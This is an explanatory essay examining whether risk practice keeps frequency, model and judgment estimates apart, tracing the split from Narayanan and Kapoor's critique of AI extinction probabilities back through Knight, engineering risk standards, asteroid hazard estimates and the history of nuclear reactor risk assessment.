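# Whether risk practice ever kept frequency, model and judgment estimates apart

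## What does the three-way split say, and what would keeping the three apart mean?

Risk assessment estimates how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Nuclear engineers do it for reactor accidents, insurers for hurricanes and car crashes, and climate scientists for the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide. A count of past cases can provide much of the estimate when an event is common, but when it is rare or has never happened, the estimator has to rely on a theory of how it would happen, on expert opinion, or, very often, on some mixture.

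*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses a division of this kind to criticize estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can back up such an estimate in three ways, that all three fail for AI, and that governments should not act on the result. Part of their argument concerns AI, but another part concerns risk estimation in general. Anyone can check that part against practice by looking at whether people who estimate risks for a living keep the three kinds of estimate separate or combine them in the same numbers.

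### Three ways to convince a skeptic

Narayanan and Kapoor sort estimates by how a forecaster could defend them to someone who doubts them. This is a separate question from what a probability is, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* treats as a foundational problem. Someone who thinks every probability is a degree of belief can still ask whether a particular one came from accident records. In all three cases, Narayanan and Kapoor add, the forecaster and the skeptic must already share some assumptions about the world that neither can prove. The cases differ in how the number follows from those assumptions.

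An inductive estimate, in Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, is a frequency estimate, a probability calculated from how often similar events happened in the past. Their example is car insurance. Suppose an insurer has records for 10,000 drivers in one city, and 600 of them had an accident last year. A new customer from that city gets a probability of 6 percent. But 1,000 of those drivers own the same make of car as the customer, and 72 of them had an accident, which gives 7.2 percent. Both counts are correct, but they use different reference classes, the sets of past cases that the analyst treats as similar enough to the one at hand. A narrower class contains cases that are more alike, but fewer of them. If only eight drivers match the customer's car, age and neighborhood, a single accident among them raises the estimate to 12.5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that the choice of data might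 change a car-accident estimate by about 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate.

A deductive estimate, or model estimate, comes from a theory or a description of how a system works. Here the example is fictional. In Conan Doyle's "The Adventure of the Six Napoleons", a thief has hidden a pearl in one of six plaster busts and is tracking them down and smashing them, because he does not know which one holds it. Holmes offers odds of exactly two to one that a stakeout will catch him. The arithmetic is short. The first three busts were empty, since the thief went on to a fourth. The pearl therefore lay in one of the last three, and the fourth had one chance in three of being the right one. With probability two-thirds it was the wrong one, and the thief still had a reason to come for the fifth. Holmes needs no statistics on burglary. He does need the thief to behave like clockwork, and to pick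 the London bust before the one in Reading. (Holmes himself, as it happens, credits the recovery of the pearl to "inductive reasoning".)

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the split in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, using poker instead of Holmes. Poker is a cleaner example because the model follows entirely from the rules of the game. A player who sees six cards, four of them hearts, with one card to come, will complete a flush with nine of the 46 unseen cards, or about 20 percent of the time.

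The third kind is the subjective or judgment estimate, which a person states from what they know, without a full calculation. For example, an engineer might look over an old footbridge and put the chance of a failure this year at 2 percent, while two colleagues say 1 percent and 9 percent. Expert elicitation uses structured procedures to get probabilities like these from specialists and combine them. The result depends on how they are combined, since the average of these three answers is 4 percent and the median is 2 percent. In the Delphi technique, one of the better-known procedures, the specialists answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed ways to quantify existential risk and found no single best method, but wanted researchers to use Delphi and similar techniques more.

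Narayanan and Kapoor think much less of subjective probabilities, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI specialists and experienced forecasters spent months estimating the chance of various catastrophes and trying to change one another's minds. The median final estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among specialists and 0.38 percent among forecasters. The 75th percentile among specialists was 12 percent, while the 25th percentile among forecasters was too small to distinguish from zero on the published graph, so the two differed by a factor of at least 100.

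### Priors and updating

The three examples keep the kinds of estimate apart because each relies almost entirely on one source, whether frequency data, a model or judgment. A standard form of statistical reasoning deliberately combines these sources.

An engineer thinks a new kind of pump fails in either 1 percent or 10 percent of years, and finds the two rates equally likely. These even odds are a prior, a starting probability distribution over the possible answers, and this prior is a judgment. Averaging the two rates gives a 5.5 percent chance of failure in the coming year. The pump then runs for ten years without failing. The probability of ten years without a failure is about 0.90 if the true rate is 1 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times) and about 0.35 if it is 10 percent. Bayes' rule weights each rate by these probabilities, so the even odds become roughly 72 to 28 in favor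 of the lower rate, a revision statisticians call updating. The chance of failure next year is then 0.72 × 1% + 0.28 × 10%, or about 3.5 percent.

The 3.5 percent figure depends on both the operating record and the engineer's judgment, so "blended estimate" is a fair name for it. The record alone, with no failures in ten years, gives zero, while the engineer's judgment alone gave 5.5 percent. A second engineer who started out 90 percent sure of the lower rate would arrive at 1.4 percent from the same ten years. More years of operation would shrink the gap between the two engineers, but for events that happen once in ten thousand years, nobody can wait long enough to collect the data.

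### What the essay concedes

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the borders as blurred. They write that the lack of a reference class for AI extinction is a matter of degree, that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one, and that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition. They picture a spectrum with coin tosses at one end, car accidents a little way along, and political events further out. For political events, they quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. A Greek exit could be classed as a failed negotiation, a country quitting an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. Extinction from AI lies beyond all of these. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent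 AI or lose control of it.

They may well be right about where AI falls on the spectrum. But if intuition picks the reference class, then every frequency estimate involves some judgment, even in car insurance. The 6 percent and the 7.2 percent above came from counting, but choosing to quote the customer figure and not the other took judgment.

A further concession does more to unsettle the split. Subjective estimation, they say, does not get around the need for an inductive or deductive basis. It only spares the forecaster from having to explain the estimate, and the intuition behind it may itself be inductive, deductive or both. So judgment is not a third source of information about the world on a par with the others. Frequency and model estimates differ from each other in the evidence behind them, while a judgment estimate differs from both in how much of that evidence the forecaster has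 laid out. If the footbridge engineer wrote down the forty similar bridges she had in mind and what became of them, her 2 percent would turn into a frequency estimate without changing its value. In the 2025 restatement Narayanan and Kapoor call only the inductive and deductive kinds "grounded", which fits this reading: the split is really a pair plus a remainder. (They also turn down the forecaster's obvious fallback, a good track record, partly because skill at predicting other events may not carry over to one so unlike them, and partly because scores hardly register a habit of overestimating very rare events.)

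Narayanan and Kapoor's last admission concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that any estimate of a catastrophic risk should allow for the chance that the estimate rests on a mistake. They find this reasonable, but point out that no model can supply the probability that the model is wrong, so forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice will always end up with guesses. They are writing about AI forecasters, but the point applies to other fields too. An engineer who raises a calculated accident probability to allow for failures nobody has thought of is guessing in the same sense. If the argument is applied fully, very few estimates outside card games and detective stories are pure model estimates.

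Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is empirical and covers only public policy, where they hold that a government owes people an explanation before it restricts them. They say they have no objection in principle to putting probabilities on unique events.

### The asteroid case

They make an exception for only one existential risk, asteroids. Combining inductive and deductive estimation works there, they write, but only because the system is purely physical. In their account, one can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. One can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and bring down agriculture worldwide.

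*The threat from cosmic flotsam* (Boslough, 2024) describes a rough power law for impacts, in which multiplying the energy by a given factor divides the frequency by another fixed factor. An airburst like the one over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, which released the energy of about half a megaton of TNT, happens every 50 years on average. One like the 1908 Tunguska explosion happens about every 500 years, and an impact by an object 10 kilometers across, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, about once in a hundred million years.

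However, extrapolating from small impacts alone would give badly wrong estimates for large ones. A table in Popular Science's *Yes, a killer asteroid could hit Earth* lists a 0.01-megaton impact every year and a 10-megaton impact every 1,000 years, so an impact with a thousand times the energy is a thousand times rarer. If that pattern held up to 100,000 megatons, the energy of an object about a kilometer across, there would be one such impact every 10 million years, but the table lists one every 700,000 years. For an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, the extrapolation is off by a factor of 100.

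Astronomers avoid the error because they have other evidence. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) takes its impact rates from the density of craters on the Moon's dark plains, which have accumulated over some three billion years. This is a frequency estimate, with the Moon as the reference class for the Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a simulation of five million asteroids, generated from a model of the real population and each followed for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a chance of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. Multiplying that by an estimated 22,800 real objects larger than 140 meters gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one impact in about 11,000 years. With one more or one fewer simulated hit, the result would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ or 6.0 × 10⁻⁵.

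The answer is in impacts per year, so it looks like a frequency, but it is a model estimate fitted to telescope surveys, not a count of impacts. The figure of 22,800 depends on an average of three published opinions about how much of the population those surveys have found so far. The estimate is credible because the earlier ones that Nugent and colleagues list, which go back to 1941 and were reached by several methods, all lie within a factor of ten of theirs.

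The second step has weaker support. Morrison and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, mostly through failed harvests. They based their threshold on calculations of dust in the upper atmosphere. An impact of 100,000 megatons would probably have an effect like that of a great volcanic eruption, while one of a million megatons would block more than 99 percent of sunlight. They set the threshold between the two, at 500,000 megatons, which corresponds to about one impact every half a million years, and warned that it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The number of people who would starve is even harder to estimate, and they say the same of society's resilience, which they call very difficult to estimate. They believe extinction would take a much larger impact, so the best-known probability in this literature is that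 of a global catastrophe, not of extinction.

Later work has not removed this weakness. *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)*, a 2019 presentation by Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, found that global effects dominate the long-term risk from asteroids. It described the current model of those effects as "based on expert opinion and driven by assumptions". Of the assumptions it varied, the impact size at which global effects begin mattered most. The average of 91 deaths a year discussed in the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) also depends on an assumed threshold, one well below the best estimate at the time, which was an asteroid 3 kilometers across. Baum's 2018 survey of the field, *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, found that research concentrates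 on the physics and says far less about what would happen to people.

So the exception is an estimate that blends frequency, model and judgment, and the judgment enters where the answer is most sensitive. I don't think this invalidates the contrast with AI.

The rate of asteroid strikes on Earth has a kind of support that no rate for AI catastrophe has. But "purely physical" describes only the asteroid and the dust, while the number of deaths depends on food stocks, trade and governments.

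### Four meanings of "kept apart"

The claim that risk practice keeps the three kinds of estimate apart could mean any of four things, and the pump example shows how much those meanings differ.

The claim might only be that the three kinds of estimate are distinct in concept, so that an engineer knows a hunch about failure rates differs from ten years of records. This is a weak claim, because anyone who has chosen a prior and then updated it with data has made that distinction, even though updating mixes the two.

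Or it might mean that analysts record them as separate inputs. The pump's file would list the engineer's even odds on one line and the ten years without a failure on another. A reader who disagreed with the engineer could then enter different odds and get 1.4 percent instead of 3.5. Mathias and colleagues could run their asteroid test because the assumption about global effects was a separate input, which they could change without altering the rest of the calculation.

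Publishing the estimates as separate results is much more demanding. The reader would see zero from the record and 5.5 percent from the engineer, reported separately. An analyst can document every source and still report a single number, and a prior is usually meant to produce one.

Finally, the three kinds of estimate might differ in which decisions they can justify. A regulator might accept failure records, but not an engineer's opinion, as grounds for closing a plant. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that insurers set prices from accident data, but they want governments to reject restrictions on AI development that rest on forecasters' guesses. Asteroid policy had no such rule. According to Boslough, the first quantitative assessment, which Clark Chapman and David Morrison published in 1994, assumed that an impact above the threshold would kill a quarter of the world's population.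 It still served as a crude framework for deciding what to do, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometer across. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a telescope survey restricts nobody's freedom, so it needs less justification than a limit on AI would.

A field can satisfy one of these and fail the others, except that nobody can enforce a rule against judgment estimates unless somebody has recorded which estimates those are. Whoever writes such a rule would also have to decide how to treat the pump's 3.5 percent, since it comes partly from the record and partly from opinion.

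## Who drew the same split before 2024, and did they rank its parts?

People were sorting probabilities by their source at least a century before Narayanan and Kapoor. The economist Frank Knight (1921) did so in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* to explain why businesses make profits. Under perfect competition they would make none, since rivals would bid up the price of labor and materials until costs equaled the selling price. Chance alone does not change that. In an example Knight borrows, champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting. If one bottle in twenty bursts, the maker charges about 5 percent more for the other nineteen, and the loss becomes a cost like any other. Few owners have enough buildings to treat fire the same way, but an insurance company covers enough of them to turn each owner's risk into a fixed premium. Knight concluded that profit must come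 from some uncertainty that nobody can convert into a fixed cost. To explain how this uncertainty differs from the risk of fire, he distinguished three types of probability.

### Knight's three types

An a priori probability follows from general principles. A perfect die lands on six one time in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find out. A statistical probability comes from counting. Insurers can't work out from general principles what share of a region's buildings will burn next year, so they tabulate past fires. The third type, the estimate, is for cases that can't validly be grouped with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who does some calculation but whose situation is too unusual for records of similar cases to help much.

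Knight's "statistical probability" is the same thing as the frequency estimate. He writes that it comes from "an inductive study of a large group of cases".

Knight's a priori probability is narrower than the model estimate, because it covers only calculations that start from equally likely alternatives, as with dice and cards. Holmes's stakeout and the poker player's flush meet that condition, but the asteroid simulation does not. Because the simulation relies on telescope surveys, it is partly statistical in Knight's terms. He has no separate category for such estimates, although they are what people today usually mean by a model. This may be why he could write that a priori probability almost never occurs in business.

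Knight's estimates resemble judgment estimates, except that he distinguishes two acts of judgment. The manufacturer first estimates how the expansion will turn out, then estimates how likely that opinion is to be right. Knight is reluctant to call the second estimate a probability, but does so because the usage was too well established to fight. It has the same form as any other probability, but he writes that it is "fatally misleading" to treat it as the objective chance that the judgment is correct. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about feelings presented as numbers, but Knight does not advise the manufacturer to ignore the number. He expects a manager to give it far more weight than statistics about other people's factories.

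### A matter of degree

Knight is not entirely consistent about how sharp the division is. He calls the difference between statistical probabilities and estimates "a matter of degree only", but a few pages later, at the end of the chapter, he wants the fallibility of opinions "radically distinguished" from probability of the other types.

Knight gives good reasons for the milder view. No two buildings are exactly alike, so every fire statistic groups things that differ somewhat. No decision is completely unique, either. One could count how many past factory extensions succeeded, although Knight doubts that anyone would act on the result. He thinks people more often look at the record of whoever is making the judgment. If a manager's confident predictions have come true 30 times out of 40, the 75 percent is a frequency whose reference class is the manager's own past decisions. In his next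 chapter, Knight adds that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped.

The line between a priori and statistical probability is not sharp either. If someone doubts that a die is fair, the only test is to throw it. A fair die would give ten sixes in a row about once in 60 million tries, so anyone who saw it happen would conclude that the die was loaded. Knight says a mathematician could then calculate the probability that it is. That calculation would also need a prior for how common loaded dice are. Conversely, an insurer who expects next year's fires to resemble last year's is assuming that unmeasured causes will go on varying at random. Knight calls this an a priori judgment, and he thinks any great confidence in a statistical probability depends on it.

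Knight reports that insurers define their classes as accurately as they can and also adjust the rate within a class to suit the particular building. Suppose that four in every thousand warehouses burn each year, and an underwriter who sees a good sprinkler system in one warehouse puts its risk at three in a thousand. The new figure is a blended estimate, since it depends on both the count and the underwriter's opinion of sprinklers. If the company set up a separate class for warehouses with sprinklers, it might get the same figure by counting alone. Knight saw a difference in form between the two procedures but was not sure they were ultimately separate. He thought the circumstances that call for an adjustment were practically always present.

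He gives no figures for the size of these adjustments, and he described the insurance business as an economist, without surveying companies. But insurance was his main example of measurable risk, and he found that even there a single rate combined counting and judgment.

Knight's ranking of the three depends on whether they are judged as logic or as guides to action. As logic, a priori probability comes first, on a level with mathematics. Statistics, which never give closely accurate results, come second, and estimates, which raise "the greatest logical difficulties of all", come last. As guides to action, the order is nearly the reverse, because business people hardly ever have an a priori probability and mostly act on estimates.

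Knight then reduced the three types to two. He reserved the word "risk" for a priori and statistical probabilities and "uncertainty" for estimates, and offered "objective" and "subjective" probability as alternative names. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 restatement has the same two categories plus one for whatever remains. But Knight's distinction separates what a business can pool and insure from what it cannot, and was not a rule about which probabilities may justify a decision. He wrote that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone dealing with a single isolated case.

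### An order of preference for engineers

Engineers later wrote a similar list into their standards, with instructions on what to use when. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards organization, published *Dependability management* (1995), a guide to analyzing the risks of technological systems. Analysts who follow it ask what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. The guide omits techniques on which the profession had not reached a satisfactory consensus, so it is good evidence of what engineers thought they should do but weaker evidence of what they did.

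Its framework closely resembles that of an earlier Canadian standard, CSA's *Risk Analysis Requirements & Guidelines* (1991). The standard has almost the same steps, from defining the scope to updating the results, and CSA describes its purpose with nearly the same three questions. Neither the standard's table of contents nor CSA's description mentions three sources of probability, so it is unclear whether the engineers' list began in Canada.

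The list appears in the standard that Russia harmonized with the IEC guide, Gosstandart of Russia's *Risk management. Risk analysis of technological systems* (2002). To estimate how often an accident will happen, analysts can use historical statistics, analytical or simulation methods, or expert opinion, singly or together. The drafters consider statistics and system models each strong where the other is weak, and recommend using both wherever possible so that each can check the other. They recommend using expert opinion when statistics and models are unavailable or insufficient.

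Suppose a company has run one type of storage tank for 400 tank-years and recorded six overflows. The frequency estimate is 0.015 overflows per tank-year. Its engineers also draw a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of component failures make a system fail. It shows that a tank overflows only if the level gauge sticks, which happens once in ten years, and the alarm then fails, which happens one time in fifty. Multiplying the two gives a model estimate of 0.002 overflows per tank-year, or less than one in 400 tank-years. Six overflows would be very unlikely if that were right, so the engineers recheck the diagram and find, say, that the gauge and the alarm share a sensor. They would have missed this if they had merged the two estimates at the start.

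So the cross-check gives analysts a practical reason to keep frequency and model estimates apart, at least until they have compared them. But model estimates can also depend on counts. Under the Russian standard, analysts take the failure rates of equipment and people from operating experience or published data. The gauge's one failure in ten years would be a count, and if it came from the same 400 tank-years, the two estimates would share part of their evidence.

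Experts are not an independent source either. Gosstandart says they should take account of all available information, including statistics, experiments and the design of the system. An expert estimate that follows this rule would already draw on the records and the engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that intuition may rest on induction or deduction.

The standard ranks the three to determine when to consult experts, but the ranking doesn't affect how much weight their estimates get afterward. If an expert estimates the alarm's failure rate because nobody has recorded one, the analyst uses that number in the multiplication like any other. The analyst must list the data and their sources in the report, so a reader could find out which figure came from an expert, but the clause on frequencies contains no instruction for a plant owner or regulator to discount the result.

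Judgment can rank last in such an order and still be used often. Tredger, Lo and colleagues (2015), in *Bias, guess and expert judgement in actuarial work*, describe expert judgment as "a method of last resort" for problems where data are sparse, missing or inapplicable, but also say it is frequently used. Both can be true if insurers often lack suitable data.

### How the order of preference disappeared

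The IEC withdrew the 1995 guide in November 2009 and partly replaced it with IEC/ISO 31010, a new standard produced jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Of the 18 ISO national bodies that voted on it, 17 approved. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011) reproduces the English text. Its clause on probability describes the same three approaches in much the same words as the Russian standard, which suggests that both descriptions come from the 1995 guide. Analysts may still use the approaches "individually or jointly".

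That clause no longer includes the instruction to check statistics against models or the advice to bring in experts when neither is enough. The use of experts now has its own entry, and the only condition is that the process be systematic and structured. One part of the old ranking remains, because analysts still have to derive the probability from an analysis of the system when historical data are unavailable or inadequate. The drafters also added a warning that events that have never happened may still occur, and that any estimate from very few cases will be very uncertain.

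The drafters do not explain the change. It may have followed from the new standard's wider scope, which covers risks of every kind, including strategic, financial and political ones. Such risks may have no failure record and no system to draw as a fault tree, so an order of preference that starts with operating data would be of little use for them.

Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces the second edition, from 2019, whose main clauses no longer contain the list. The clause on collecting information mentions literature reviews, observations and expert opinion together, and adds that data can include model output. By that definition, the 0.002 from the tank's fault tree would count as data. According to the clause on models, every step of building one can involve expert judgment.

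A version of the list remains in an informative annex, which sets no requirements. The annex says analysts can estimate a likelihood by extrapolating from historical data, by combining the failure rates of components, or by simulation. The last two replace the old category of models. A separate paragraph covers expert opinion and recommends formal elicitation methods because they make the use of judgment visible. Elsewhere, the document says that data should inform expert opinion wherever possible, and it lists heavy reliance on opinion, unreliable data and oversimplified methods as reasons why a result may be uncertain. It does not, however, set a rule that data come first.

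Other parts of the annex explain how to combine data with judgment. The entry on Bayesian analysis notes that problems with both data and subjective information are common, and presents the procedure from the pump example as a way to use the two together. An analyst can also build the prior from data on similar situations, so it need not be pure judgment.

Event trees can combine all three sources. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Under the 2019 text, the analyst may take each safeguard's failure probability from expert judgment, data or a fault tree. For the storage tank, plant records might show that the gauge sticks 0.1 times a year, a fault tree for the alarm might give one failure in fifty, and an experienced supervisor might guess that an operator would miss the rising level three times in ten. Multiplying the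 three gives 0.0006 overflows a year, or about one in 1,700 years. The international standard treats combining a frequency, a model and a judgment in this way as routine.

### Grading the methods for existential risk

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) wrote the closest predecessor by subject, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, which reviews estimates for 13 kinds of existential hazard and was reprinted in a 2024 book. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they set aside the dispute over what probability is and look at how people arrived at their numbers, but they divide the methods differently.

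Beard and colleagues file frequency estimates under modeling, together with fault trees and climate simulations, on the ground that nobody can study human extinction empirically. To estimate the risk of human extinction from records of past eruptions or wars, a researcher has to assume that some regularity continues beyond the record, and that assumption is already a simple model. Beard and colleagues divide opinions into two families, one for the views of individuals and simple averages of them, and one for structured procedures such as Delphi.

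Another family contains arguments that use no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in human history as a random draw. A random draw has a 95 percent chance of falling outside the first 5 percent of all the humans who will ever live. Anyone who accepts the premise can therefore be 95 percent confident that the total will be less than 20 times the number born so far. This is presumably a model estimate, though the model includes no cause of extinction. Beard and colleagues found that different versions of the argument give very different results, from a less than 2.5 percent chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20 percent chance within the next century.

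They graded ten methods on four criteria: rigor, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. Six of them are enough to show the pattern.

| Method | Rigor | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
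| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Engineers following the 1995 guide would start with the historical record and call in experts last. Beard and colleagues rate structured elicitation well above extrapolation from the record on rigor, and they rate even one person's opinion slightly above it. The two rankings are compatible because they apply to different problems. A company with 400 tank-years of experience can count overflows, but no record of past catastrophes includes a human extinction. Beard and colleagues call their assessment informal, and the grades are their own judgments.

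Their worst example of disagreement involves a model. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and so did Fouchier. Both sides multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it would escape and spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The whole difference came from their inputs, which depended on how each side read the safety record.

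By their count, 45 percent of the sources, including every one that discussed AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They did not conclude that researchers should discard such estimates.

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who had reviewed the same problem earlier, proposed giving the results of all the methods to a panel of experts, who would then state an overall probability. Beard and colleagues objected that this would homogenize quite different perspectives and could lose insight and introduce bias. They preferred that researchers choose the method that suits their purpose and resources. Their objection supports keeping results separate, but it applies equally to a good expert survey and a good simulation.

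Seth Baum, who wrote the 2018 survey of asteroid research, argued in a published reply that there is a trade-off between rigor and accessibility. Beard and colleagues accepted this but answered that the field could improve on both, because many researchers had not yet taken easy steps such as writing down their reasoning or stating how uncertain they were. The two sides largely agreed, and Beard and colleagues again stressed that whether a probability claim is appropriate depends on the setting in which someone makes it.

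No source shows that Narayanan and Kapoor drew on Knight, the engineering standards or Beard and colleagues. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that there are "basically only three known ways" to convince a skeptic, so they do not seem to claim they invented the list. Their list's resemblance to earlier ones is weak evidence of borrowing, since anyone who asks where a probability came from is likely to think of records, calculations and opinions. The closest match is the engineers' list of statistics, system models and experts, which comes from a field far from the AI debate. Beard and colleagues wrote about the same risks as Narayanan and Kapoor, but they grouped past frequencies and models together.

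## How is the probability of a reactor accident put together?

The storage tank's overflow rate was the product of a count, a fault-tree estimate and a guess. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident similarly, but with far more inputs. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, combines the probabilities of the failures that could lead to an accident. American engineers took more than twenty years to get a usable number from it, and for most of that time they could say much more about how bad an accident would be than about how likely it was.

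### Consequences without a probability

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated US nuclear power until the mid-1970s, first relied on distance for reactor safety. Its safety committee, led by the physicist Edward Teller, wanted an empty zone around every reactor. The zone's radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site in Washington State needed five miles. According to Bartel's history, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), the rule soon proved unworkable even at remote Hanford, where some zones crossed the site boundary.

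Reactor designers planned for a list of "credible" accidents, such as the loss of outside power. They left out a meteor strike, which they considered possible but not credible. Calling an accident credible was a judgment estimate without a number.

In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford operation proposed replacing such judgments with a calculation. Analysts would treat a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the probability of each link, and combine the estimates. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff could not think of every path to failure, and their failure data did not suit the method. Neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both statistics and reactors.

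The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no method for calculating the probability of a reactor accident when it published its first large study of civilian reactor accidents in 1957. The study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), calculated the damage from the worst possible accident at a typical reactor and described such an accident as extremely unlikely. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* gives the worst case as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. The AEC also polled experts, whose answers came to around one chance in a million per reactor per year, but it added that nobody could ever know the exact value. According to Bartel, some experts refused to give a number because doing so would support the idea that a number was possible.

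In 1964 Congress asked for an update. Reactors had grown, so the calculated consequences were worse, and the AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation to put them in perspective by estimating their probability. The operating data were sparse, so the firm could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years on average. This was only an upper limit, because a short record without a major accident can rule out only high rates. As the American Nuclear Society points out, a fleet of 1,000 reactors at that limit would average two major accidents a year.

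Bartel reports that the firm's calculations also produced figures between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The highest figure was 200,000 times lower than the upper limit from the operating record. The two results are consistent, but the AEC could learn very little from them. Its staff attributed much of the error to the calculations' poor handling of failures with a common cause, and the AEC never published the update.

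### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but committed to a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC directed more than 50 contractors and staff for three years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *The Reactor Safety Study*, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had by then developed fault trees into a tool suitable for reactors. The NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the final version in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

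Rasmussen's team started with events such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. For each one they drew an event tree of the safety systems that would then have to work, and for each system they drew a fault tree of the component failures that could disable it. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch and added the results, which gave a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year that the core would melt. In the executive summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people.

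The failure rates at the bottom of the fault trees are in an appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975). The analysts collected values from handbooks, the armed forces, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants. For any one component, the values generally agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100. The analysts plotted them, decided how much weight to give each, and chose a range that covered about 90 percent of them. They relied on the experience of people who worked in reliability and plant operation to make these decisions, and they rounded each end of the range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten.

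Industrial sources put the chance that an emergency diesel generator would fail to start at anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The analysts chose a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, which left out the most favorable records. The highest industrial value for the chance that a running generator would stop was 1 in 1,000 per hour. The analysts set the upper end of their range, which was for emergency loads, thirty times higher, so that limit could not have come directly from the industrial records.

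Calculating failure rates from nuclear plant records also took some estimating. In 1972 the utilities reported about 700 failures and anomalies, of which 303 were relevant and came from the 17 plants that had operated all year. To get the failure rate for a type of component, the analysts divided its number of failures by the number of plants, the average number of such components in a plant's safety systems, and the 8,760 hours in a year. They had to estimate the number of components, because the utilities had kept their records with little thought of calculating rates from them. Pumps accounted for 8 percent of the failures, or about 24. If the average plant had 20 such pumps, the rate would be about 8 in a million per hour, which rounds to 1 in 100,000 on the study's scale. With 40 pumps, it would be half as high and round to 3 in a million.

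The ranges were therefore blended estimates before anyone put them into a fault tree. Their meaning was also somewhat unclear. The analysts treated each range as describing how the failure rate varied across a population of 100 plants, but added that one could equally read it as a Bayesian prior. A wide range means that plants differ under the first reading, whereas under the second it means that the analyst does not know the rate, even if it is the same at every plant.

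### Updating one failure rate

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the risk consultants Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick set out a more orderly way to combine the evidence. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a turbine will shut down unexpectedly at one plant. Kaplan and Garrick divide the evidence into general knowledge of the turbine and how the plant runs it, the record of similar turbines elsewhere, and the plant's own record. The first two go into the prior, and the plant's record updates it.

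The same procedure works for a cooling pump that runs all the time, whose failure rate per hour, λ, is unknown. A convenient prior for λ is a gamma distribution, a curve set by two numbers, called here the shape and the time. With a shape of 0.5 and a time of 5,000 hours, the height of the curve at each λ is proportional to λ^(0.5−1) × e^(−5,000λ). This is roughly like assuming that half a failure has already occurred in 5,000 hours. The mean of the distribution is the shape divided by the time, or 1 failure in 10,000 hours.

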